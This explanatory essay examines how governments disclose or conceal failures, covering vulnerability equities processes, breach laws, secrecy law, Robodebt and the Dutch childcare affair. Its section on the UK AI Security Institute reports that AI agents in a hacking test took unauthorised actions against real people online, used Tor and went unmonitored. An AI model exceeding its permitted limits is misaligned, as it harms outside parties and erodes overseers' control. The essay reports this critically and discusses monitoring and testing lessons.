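GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its equities process in November 2018. The default is to disclose a flaw unless keeping it secret serves an overriding national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each case first. If they can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, which includes other departments, and the hardest cases go to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre. At least once a year, officials review any flaw they have kept secret.

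The process excludes flaws that a partner has already reviewed, and flaws in products that are insecure by design or that their makers no longer support. The head of the Cyber Security Centre is a sensible choice as chair because the centre protects British networks, but the centre is part of GCHQ. The American board at least includes departments that don't answer to an intelligence chief. However, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides an outside check by reviewing how GCHQ runs the process.

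A Chinese rule works in the opposite direction. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network hardware and software to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. It also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is ready, and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

The American and British governments decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they have found, whereas the Chinese rule requires the maker to tell the government, usually before a patch exists. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that organisations linked to China's civilian intelligence service also receive data from the ministry's database. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule might explain a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days, although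 the timing alone doesn't show that the rule caused the rise.

A case from late 2021 shows how seriously Chinese officials take the duty to report software flaws to the government. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used by companies worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it, which most countries would consider the right thing to do. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

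### Flaws in the government's own systems

A state can exploit a flaw in someone else's product, but a failure of its own system is mainly a liability. If the NSA discloses a zero-day in Windows, it loses a way to spy but takes little blame, because Microsoft wrote the code. An agency that discloses that its own database is insecure loses nothing useful, but it exposes itself to blame and, if it hasn't fixed the problem yet, gives attackers the details.

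Governments therefore have good reason to debate whether to disclose each zero-day, but much less reason to let an agency decide whether to admit its own breach. American rules mostly reflect this distinction.

In September 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to accept vulnerability reports from outsiders. Each agency had to publish a policy with instructions for reporting flaws and a promise not to pursue legal action against researchers who acted in good faith. An agency may ask researchers to keep a flaw secret for a reasonable period, but not permanently. It also may not submit reported flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), so researchers don't have to worry that intelligence agencies will keep the flaw secret so they can exploit it.

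CISA set up a shared platform for these reports, and CISA (2024) says outside researchers play a vital role in securing federal networks. In 2023, the platform received 7,058 submissions, of which 1,094 were valid, and 872 flaws were fixed, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. CISA counted 250 critical vulnerabilities. The government can therefore say how many of the reported flaws in its own websites it fixed that year, but not how many of the 39 vulnerabilities it disclosed through the VEP were patched. The order doesn't cover military or intelligence systems, though the Pentagon has had its own reporting policy since 2016.

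Agencies have a stricter duty to report breaches than to reveal software flaws. Under a 2014 law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, an agency must notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred. The White House budget office, OMB, defines "major" as likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence. The agency itself decides whether an incident qualifies and when it has a reasonable basis to think so, so a reluctant agency has some room to delay.

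OMB also publishes yearly incident totals. Its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) draws on information from the Department of Homeland Security and from agencies' chief information officers and inspectors general (internal watchdogs with some independence). Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal year 2023 and classed 11 as major. Most of the others were probably minor, but readers have to trust the agencies' judgement about which ones were.

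### The OPM breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, including background checks on people who apply for security clearances. These checks cover debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts, so a foreign spy service would value them highly.

The US Office of Personnel Management learned in March 2014 that hackers were in its network. It watched them for two months before removing them. Short-term secrecy was legitimate because an announcement would have warned the hackers. The public learned of the intrusion that July from the New York Times. By then, a second intruder had entered with a contractor's credentials and would stay for almost a year.

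OPM detected the second intrusion on 15 April 2015 and announced it on 4 June, 50 days later. It first said the breach affected the personnel records of about four million people. On 9 July it added that the hackers had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people, and its director resigned the next day. In September it raised its estimate of stolen fingerprint records from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

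The rising totals don't by themselves show concealment, because working out what intruders have copied takes time. But Republicans on the House Oversight Committee concluded in 2016 that OPM had misled Congress and the public about the damage. OPM's inspector general had warned about its security for years, and in late 2014 had recommended shutting down some systems that lacked valid security approval. Although the law could make OPM report a breach, it couldn't make the agency fix these weaknesses.

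### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 to investigate cyberattacks, roughly as independent investigators work out why an aircraft crashed. The board had about 15 members from government and private companies, and it couldn't force anyone to give evidence.

The order required the board to start by reviewing the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used a contaminated software update to enter at least nine federal agencies. The board reviewed the Log4j flaw instead and never produced a SolarWinds report. Homeland Security officials said others had already studied the attack closely. A full review would have had to examine why federal defences missed the hackers for months, and CISA, which supported the board, was partly responsible for those defences.

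The board's best-known report, from 2024, covered how a Chinese group stole email from American officials, including the commerce secretary, through Microsoft's cloud service. The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft. The report was unusually blunt for a public document about a powerful government supplier, but the board hadn't really tested whether it could criticise a government agency in the same way.

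On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and its work stopped before it could publish any findings. Because the board existed by executive order, the new administration didn't need Congress's agreement to dismiss its members. The dismissal covered every committee, so it isn't good evidence that anyone wanted to stop that particular inquiry.

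### Gold Eagle

By 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than many organisations could fix them. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the policy expert Melissa Hathaway points to growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as American and Chinese AI systems get better at finding flaws (abstract in Schneier, 2026).

In Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, President Trump called for a clearinghouse where AI developers, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate repairs to software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, participation is voluntary, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) manage the programme. It checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to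 software makers through CISA's existing disclosure system. Organisations still have to report actual incidents elsewhere.

Gold Eagle is designed to get flaws fixed, but it also gives the government early knowledge of many unpatched ones. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the order had the Treasury consult the Secretary of War, through the director of the NSA, when setting it up. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identifies several questions that the launch announcement left open, including how long participants will keep findings to themselves and whether a software company may warn its own customers.

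The NSA's involvement is reasonable because it has defensive expertise, but a public promise to keep these reports out of the VEP would reassure companies. A similar promise already covers agencies' own websites. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had oversold the programme, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

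### The cryptography dispute

Most flaws that go through Gold Eagle are coding mistakes, which a maker can patch. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). These flaws are harder to repair because they lie in the mathematics itself and not in any one program. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

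On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies had told the government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". On the day of the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

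This was close to one of the VEP's intermediate options, in which the government tells people how to protect themselves but not what the flaw is. This is sensible when the repair means replacing a standard across the whole internet, because a full description would help attackers until the replacement was complete. But withholding the details can also cause confusion, as these warnings did. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had broken modern encryption.

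The dispute is about what the NSA privately asked for. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October, and the sources said Google's work had largely stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also describes a request to pause but is unsure whether every company complied. The companies' joint statement doesn't announce a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like polite disagreement with the NSA.

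According to Geo News, the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do this kind of sensitive work, and a requirement that it see significant findings first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead.

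The evidence on rediscovery supports Soghoian on this point. Two companies had separately found weaknesses within months, and one of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones. A pause might still give people time to replace vulnerable systems, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. But the NSA also breaks codes, and seeing new weaknesses first would help it do that. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

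They also cannot tell how long the government waited before it warned the public. VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer, which suggests a delay of several months, but the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

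## Which laws let a government keep a failure secret, and which forbid it?

Several laws let a government withhold evidence it holds of its own AI failures from journalists, victims and judges. It doesn't need to ask anyone to cooperate, whereas the NSA reportedly had to ask AI companies to pause their cryptography research. The leading American case on withholding evidence from judges arose from a plane crash.

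### The Reynolds case

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The crash killed six of the crew and three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report (Aldisert, 2005, *Herring v. United States*).

The Air Force first argued that its own regulations kept accident reports private. When the trial judge rejected this, it added that the plane had been on a secret mission and that releasing the report would harm national security. It offered to let the three surviving crew members testify about anything that wasn't classified. The judge wanted to read the report privately to check it for secrets, but the government refused. He therefore treated the government's negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000.

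In 1953 the Supreme Court overturned the award in *United States v. Reynolds*. No judge had read the report, but the Court saw a reasonable danger that it would mention the secret equipment, and thought the widows should have tried questioning the survivors first. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award. The state secrets privilege, the US government's power to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, still rests on this decision.

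In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and ordered this one. It mentioned secret electronic equipment but didn't describe how it worked. Much of the report was about the engine fire, and it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields its own technical orders required. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends American journalists' legal rights, concludes that the records described negligence and that the military's sworn statements to the court were false.

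The government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Clement, Keisler and colleagues, counters that the report revealed that the project needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. The report also described the repairs the Air Force had ordered for engine trouble. A trial judge agreed that such details could have helped an enemy.

The families asked the courts to reopen the settlement for fraud, and in 2005 an appeal court refused. Because they alleged that sworn statements were false, they had to show that the statements had no truthful reading. The Secretary of the Air Force had objected to revealing information about the plane's "operation or performance", and the judges took this to include the ordinary workings of a B-29. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether the report revealed anything about the mission. Their ruling that there was no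 fraud was much narrower than a ruling that the secrecy was justified.

The claim that an engine fire was a military secret is not very convincing. The Soviet Union had been flying its own copy of the B-29 since 1947. Clement and colleagues knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified, and they argued from this that the widows could have proved their case without the report. An officer in 1950 might still have sincerely worried about releasing the lines that described the mission. But a judge who read the report in private could have removed those lines and given the widows the rest.

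### Six ways to withhold a failure

Suppose an American border agency's AI system wrongly flags hundreds of travellers as security risks. The agency could use up to six legal tools to keep the failure secret, roughly in this order.

The US government could keep an AI failure secret by classifying its records. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets the current rules, lets an authorised official classify information in any of eight categories if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. One category covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, which would fit many AI failures in security work. Secrecy normally lasts ten years but can last 25, and sometimes longer. Officials aren't supposed to classify information when they have significant doubts about the need, but the order gives nobody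 a right to sue if they do.

If a journalist asks for the system's error rate, the agency can invoke the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). These cover classified information, internal deliberation, such as a memo recommending that the agency switch the system off, and law enforcement records that could help people evade detection. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements that witnesses had given to its crash investigators. The safety argument for this is reasonable. As the Air Force's chief lawyer had argued in the Reynolds case, people will be less willing to admit mistakes to investigators if their words may become public.

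Sometimes an agency can refuse even to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to stop press coverage of the ship, the agency wouldn't say whether it had any. An ordinary refusal reveals that records exist, while a Glomar response can conceal even that. For this to work, an agency has to give the same answer when it has no records.

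A traveller who sues the government can demand documents that a journalist can't get, but the government can then claim the state secrets privilege. The case then either continues without the secret evidence or ends. In 2004 the CIA held Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, in Afghanistan for months after mistaking him for a terrorism suspect. An American appeal court ended his lawsuit in 2007 because the case couldn't go ahead without state secrets, although newspapers had already reported the mistake in detail. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled in his favour against Macedonia, whose officials had handed him over to the CIA.

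Immunity can prevent a trial altogether. A 1946 law lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence, and the widows relied on it. But it excludes officials' policy judgements, and a decision to use an AI system despite a known error rate might count as one. Since 1950 members of the armed forces have also been unable to sue over injuries from their service. Military suppliers have some protection too, if the government approved a reasonably precise design, the product matched it, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about. Without a viable lawsuit, nobody can use the courts to demand the documents.

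An agency's contract with its supplier may also forbid it to share test results or technical details. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that a firm doesn't have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. An agency that has signed such a contract can truthfully tell a journalist that it isn't free to publish the results, though it could have negotiated different terms.

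### The ban on hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of Obama's order bars American officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, "inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment. The ban was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under the order.

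The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's purpose. A report on the border agency's errors could embarrass the agency and also show smugglers how to avoid being flagged. The official who classifies it needs to describe only the smuggling risk, and nobody else can easily prove that the real reason was to avoid embarrassment.

People with authorised access to classified information may challenge its classification, and their agencies must protect them from retribution. The public can't bring these challenges. Government employees brought hundreds of them in the 2017 fiscal year and won 8%, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). Most came from a few agencies.

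Someone who loses a challenge to a classification decision can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members represent the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence director and other parts of the executive branch. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records one such appeal that year, from someone at the NSA. The panel sided with the agency but told it to mark more precisely which parts were secret.

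Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document and can appeal to an appeals panel if it refuses. The panel decided 14 of these appeals in fiscal 2024, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that rate it would need about 86 years to clear the queue, although it also closed 44 appeals without ruling on them. The 14 decisions covered 33 documents, of which the panel released 20 in full and six in part. These documents may not be typical, but the releases suggest that agencies keep a good deal secret for longer than they need to.

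More than half of the pending declassification appeals were filed because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The new procedures let the appeals panel send such a case back to the agency, which may get another year to answer. That could shorten the queue, but it does little to penalize agencies for missing deadlines.

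Even conscientious officials may lack good instructions. When ISOO inspected nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify, it found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader.

### The public interest in Britain

Most exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act, including the general one for national security, come with a public-interest test. Even if releasing information would cause some harm, a public body must release it unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Scottish information commissioner ordered the release of most of the Coulport files under Scotland's own rules, which likewise let him read the documents and overrule the body that held them.

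American judges can also inspect classified records in a FOIA case, though they usually defer to the agency. They ask whether the agency classified the information properly, and a strong public interest in a failure doesn't override a valid classification.

Britain's public interest test doesn't apply to information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, which is exempt however much the public would benefit from it. If a British border agency's AI system failed, the agency would have to weigh the public interest before withholding its own records, but probably not if GCHQ had supplied the system. Ministers can also veto some disclosure orders, as they did in 2009 to keep cabinet minutes about the Iraq war secret.

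### Whistleblowers with security clearances

American law protects most federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. If the information is classified, the protection covers reports to approved recipients, such as an inspector general, but not reports to a newspaper.

Intelligence agency staff come under separate rules. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting intelligence director held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine after government lawyers advised that it didn't meet the definition. The congressional intelligence committees received it only after the dispute became public.

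An analyst who thinks an AI tool is unreliable could face the same difficulty, because an "urgent concern" doesn't include a difference of opinion about policy, and managers might say they knew about the errors and decided to accept them. Managers can also damage someone's career by withdrawing their security clearance. The rules forbid managers to retaliate this way, but courts rarely review these decisions.

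The gap in whistleblower protection is wider in Britain. The main employment protections don't cover the armed forces or intelligence agency staff, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. A GCHQ employee who gave a newspaper proof of a dangerous AI failure could go to prison even if the story led the government to fix the system.

### When harmless facts add up

Governments sometimes withhold individually harmless facts on the grounds that an adversary could combine them, an argument often called the mosaic theory. The Scottish environment regulator made this argument for the Coulport files. Judge Aldisert accepted a version of it, writing that judges could hardly know which seemingly trivial details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

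The mosaic argument, that harmless facts can be dangerous when combined, is sometimes right. One document might give a convoy's departure time, another its route and a third the number of guards, and an attacker with all three could work out where to wait. But nearly any fact could be part of some mosaic, and outsiders can't disprove a danger that they aren't allowed to see. Obama's order was meant to limit the argument's use by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified facts only if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the standard for secrecy and isn't apparent from the separate items.

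### The Pentagon's weapons reports

In 1983 Congress set up a Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), that checks whether new weapons work before mass production. American troops in Vietnam had received inadequately tested M16 rifles that failed in combat. The office's annual reports describe the faults it finds, so the public might expect to find out from them if, say, a drone's AI failed its combat tests.

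On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* An official said the office had moved the reports to a secure site, which requires a military access card.

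One law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report, with no limits on who may see it, if the original is classified or restricted. A second law requires the Pentagon to post reports it owes Congress on a public website. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says that removing the reports, all of which were unclassified, appears to break federal law. The second law is the more direct problem for the Pentagon, because it could give Congress an unrestricted report and still fail to publish it.

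The security argument is serious, though, because weapons stay in service for decades and a weakness from 2005 may still matter. One report might reveal that a radar loses targets in heavy rain, a later one that the repair is behind schedule, and a third that the navy is fitting the same radar to new ships. Officials cleared each report for release when finding such links took a human analyst. If the 25 years of reports contain 5,000 useful facts (an invented figure), those facts form about 12.5 million pairs. No team of people would check them all, but an AI system could quickly search them for the dangerous ones. The Pentagon can also put the reports back if removing them proves to be a mistake, but it can't take back a report that an adversary has read.

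Adversaries have had up to 25 years to read these reports, and any serious intelligence service presumably has copies, which weakens this argument. Removing the links mostly inconveniences other readers. On 17 August, POGO found that the files were still available on the Pentagon's website to anyone who knew their addresses, and it published its own collection of them.

The argument works better for future reports, because the Pentagon could leave the most dangerous details out of the public version. The Scottish commissioner allowed similar omissions for building names and repair dates at Coulport. If the whole collection does reveal a secret, officials could also classify it as a compilation, but they would have to be able to describe the damage disclosure would cause. The Pentagon has avoided that requirement by restricting the reports while leaving them unclassified. It could strengthen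 its case by running an AI system on the reports and showing the result to members of Congress in private.

The Pentagon also removed these reports from its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before AI could have analysed them. Tom Christie, who ran the testing office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports back online. The Pentagon therefore wanted to hide the reports before it had the AI argument, though this doesn't prove that the argument is a pretext.

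The office had also been producing less information that could be withheld. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered cuts that reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to Warren and Norcross (2026), or from 251 to 152, according to POGO. A Pentagon spokesman told CNN that the aim was to eliminate duplicated work. But *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Those staff said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

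Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also asked him to answer 26 questions by 26 August, including what analysis had led to the removal. The Pentagon has responded publicly with its security argument. Defense News reported on 31 August that readers still needed an access card, and mentioned no answer to the letter. When Responsible Statecraft asked about future annual reports, the Pentagon official didn't say whether the public could read them.

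## What have governments disclosed when their own AI systems failed?

Welfare departments can rarely argue, as the Pentagon could about its weapons reports, that publication would help an enemy. Yet the Australian and Dutch governments spent years denying serious failures in how they pursued benefit overpayments and fraud. Britain's welfare department released evidence of bias in its fraud model only after a legal charity asked for it.

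### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office mostly holds annual totals. From 2015 the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, that compared those totals with the fortnightly earnings people had reported. If the figures didn't match, the recipient had to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

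Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

Robodebt was simple automation with no machine learning, so it falls outside many definitions of AI. It is still the best-documented case of a government defending a faulty automated system, because a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, obtained the internal papers.

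In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was not consistent with the law. Ministers approved the scheme the next year, based on a proposal stating that it needed no new legislation.

By January 2017 recipients, journalists and welfare groups were complaining loudly, so the errors themselves were no secret. What outsiders lacked was the legal advice, and they missed several other chances to learn that the scheme was unlawful:

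- Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several 2017 cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal, which would have brought the argument into the open.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled him.
- In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department left it as a draft.

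The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

Legal Aid lawyers forced the admission with two test cases in 2019. The government cancelled the first claimant's debt, which removed the need for a judgment, but the second case went ahead. On 19 November the government stopped relying on averages alone. Eight days later, and five years after its own lawyers had raised the problem, it accepted in the Federal Court that the second claimant's debt was unlawful.

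A federal judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. A Labor government set up the Royal Commission soon after winning power in 2022, and had little reason to protect the previous government. The Commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

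Robodebt also gives a rough estimate of what concealment cost the government. The first class action brought A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. When the judge approved that settlement in 2021, he remarked that one should usually prefer a stuff-up to a conspiracy as an explanation. The Commission then published evidence of what officials had known, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Part of the increase may reflect a new government's greater willingness to settle, but most of it looks like the extra blame for concealment (*m* in the earlier model).

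### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax service pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it treated thousands of them as fraudsters over small errors or missing paperwork. A parent who couldn't document part of the fees might have to repay a whole year's allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

Machine learning was involved, though it wasn't the main cause. From 2013 a model trained on past cases scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand without knowing why the scores were high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

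The model only helped choose whom to check. Officials and judges applied the harsh repayment rules, and officials also cut off groups of parents without using the model. In 2014, for instance, they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childcare agency.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax service, wrote a memo about those families. She concluded that the service had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in October 2020. (In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.)

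Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages of blacked-out text. They couldn't tell what they had supposedly done wrong, which made it hard to appeal.

Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL kept reporting on the affair, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. Leijten was in opposition, but Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so his questions embarrassed his own side. By late 2019 the government had accepted that it owed the first group of parents compensation. In May 2020 the tax service admitted giving people extra scrutiny because they held a second nationality.

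The parliamentary inquiry that followed also drew attention to the "Rutte doctrine", the practice of not giving parliament the internal advice that officials exchanged while making policy. It was named after the prime minister, Mark Rutte. A memo like Palmen's could therefore stay private without anyone deciding to suppress it. In January 2021 Rutte's government resigned over the affair and promised to release more of this advice.

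Rutte's party won the general election two months later. The pandemic dominated that campaign, so the result is weak evidence, but it suggests that the officials who kept quiet may have overestimated how much blame voters would assign for the failure.

### Britain's benefit fraud model

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, usually wait about five weeks for the first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent. A staff member then reviews each flagged request.

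In a February 2024 fairness analysis, the department found that the model wrongly picked out some groups more than others, with statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. But that summer the department said publicly that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request, and The Guardian reported it in December 2024. The department had removed details of which groups fared worse, and it had not tested for bias by race or sex.

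Whether this was concealment depends on how much weight one gives to staff review. The department argued that a human always made the final decision, so a skewed list of suspects didn't mean skewed refusals. That is a fair point about refusals, but someone wrongly listed may still wait longer for money they need for food. The department could also have published the analysis along with its argument.

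| | Type of system | Scale of harm | From internal warning to admission | Who forced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Simple automation | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | 5 years | Legal Aid lawyers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning for some checks, officials for the rest | About 40,000 recognised victims | Nearly 3 years | Journalists and members of parliament |
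| British fraud model | Machine learning | Unknown | 10 months, to the release of a partial analysis | A legal charity |

The delay was shortest in the case with the least known harm, which may be a coincidence. None of the three governments volunteered the information.

The type of system affected what outsiders could discover. Anyone with old payslips and a calculator could show that a Robodebt demand was wrong, and thousands of people did. But a claimant whom the British model picks out can't tell whether it is biased, because one case doesn't show how often the model wrongly picks out people in different groups. Suppose it does so for 2% of one group and 4% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an outsider would need records on about 1,100 people in each group. The department holds those records, so outsiders had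 to ask it for the answer.

### The AI Security Institute's week

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed more about its July 2026 incident, and much sooner. On 28 July it found that AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people online, and on 4 August it published an account of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

AISI told the code-sharing site GitHub before it told the public. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted other affected people and organisations. Warning the people at risk first is right, and it delayed public disclosure by only a few days.

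AISI published enough figures for readers to check its summary. It reported failures in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but that total combines seven models with different failure rates. AISI listed 43 runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions at nine, which is a rate of 21%, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The American government's figures on software flaws, by contrast, don't include the totals needed to work out a rate.

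Besides the open internet access and the faulty instructions, AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff learned of it three days later only because general security monitoring flagged traffic on Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't finish the task within the permitted limits. AISI didn't treat this as a complete excuse, because agents in other runs had what they needed and still broke the limits. It also acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm.

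Outside experts criticised the lack of monitoring more than the disclosure. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice and said AISI was right to disclose what had happened, though he too wanted better monitoring.

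AISI then looked for earlier failures it might have missed. By the time of the announcement, it had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A body trying to limit damage to its reputation would have had good reason not to search its archives.

The follow-up came on 23 October, 80 days after the first account. Its main new finding for other governments was that models from other companies behaved similarly when Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the test in a simulation, although Mythos 5 was the most prone to this behaviour. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks it's in a simulation. Other testing bodies could use that advice even if they haven't had an incident themselves.

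Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. Readers could compare the two, but neither was independent, because one came from the body that ran the test and the other from the company that made the model. The outside review that AISI had planned with METR was separate.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it.

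AP (2026) reports that Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, and several American outlets reported at least 175 in March. Investigators couldn't easily narrow the range because Iran shut down the internet, kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names.

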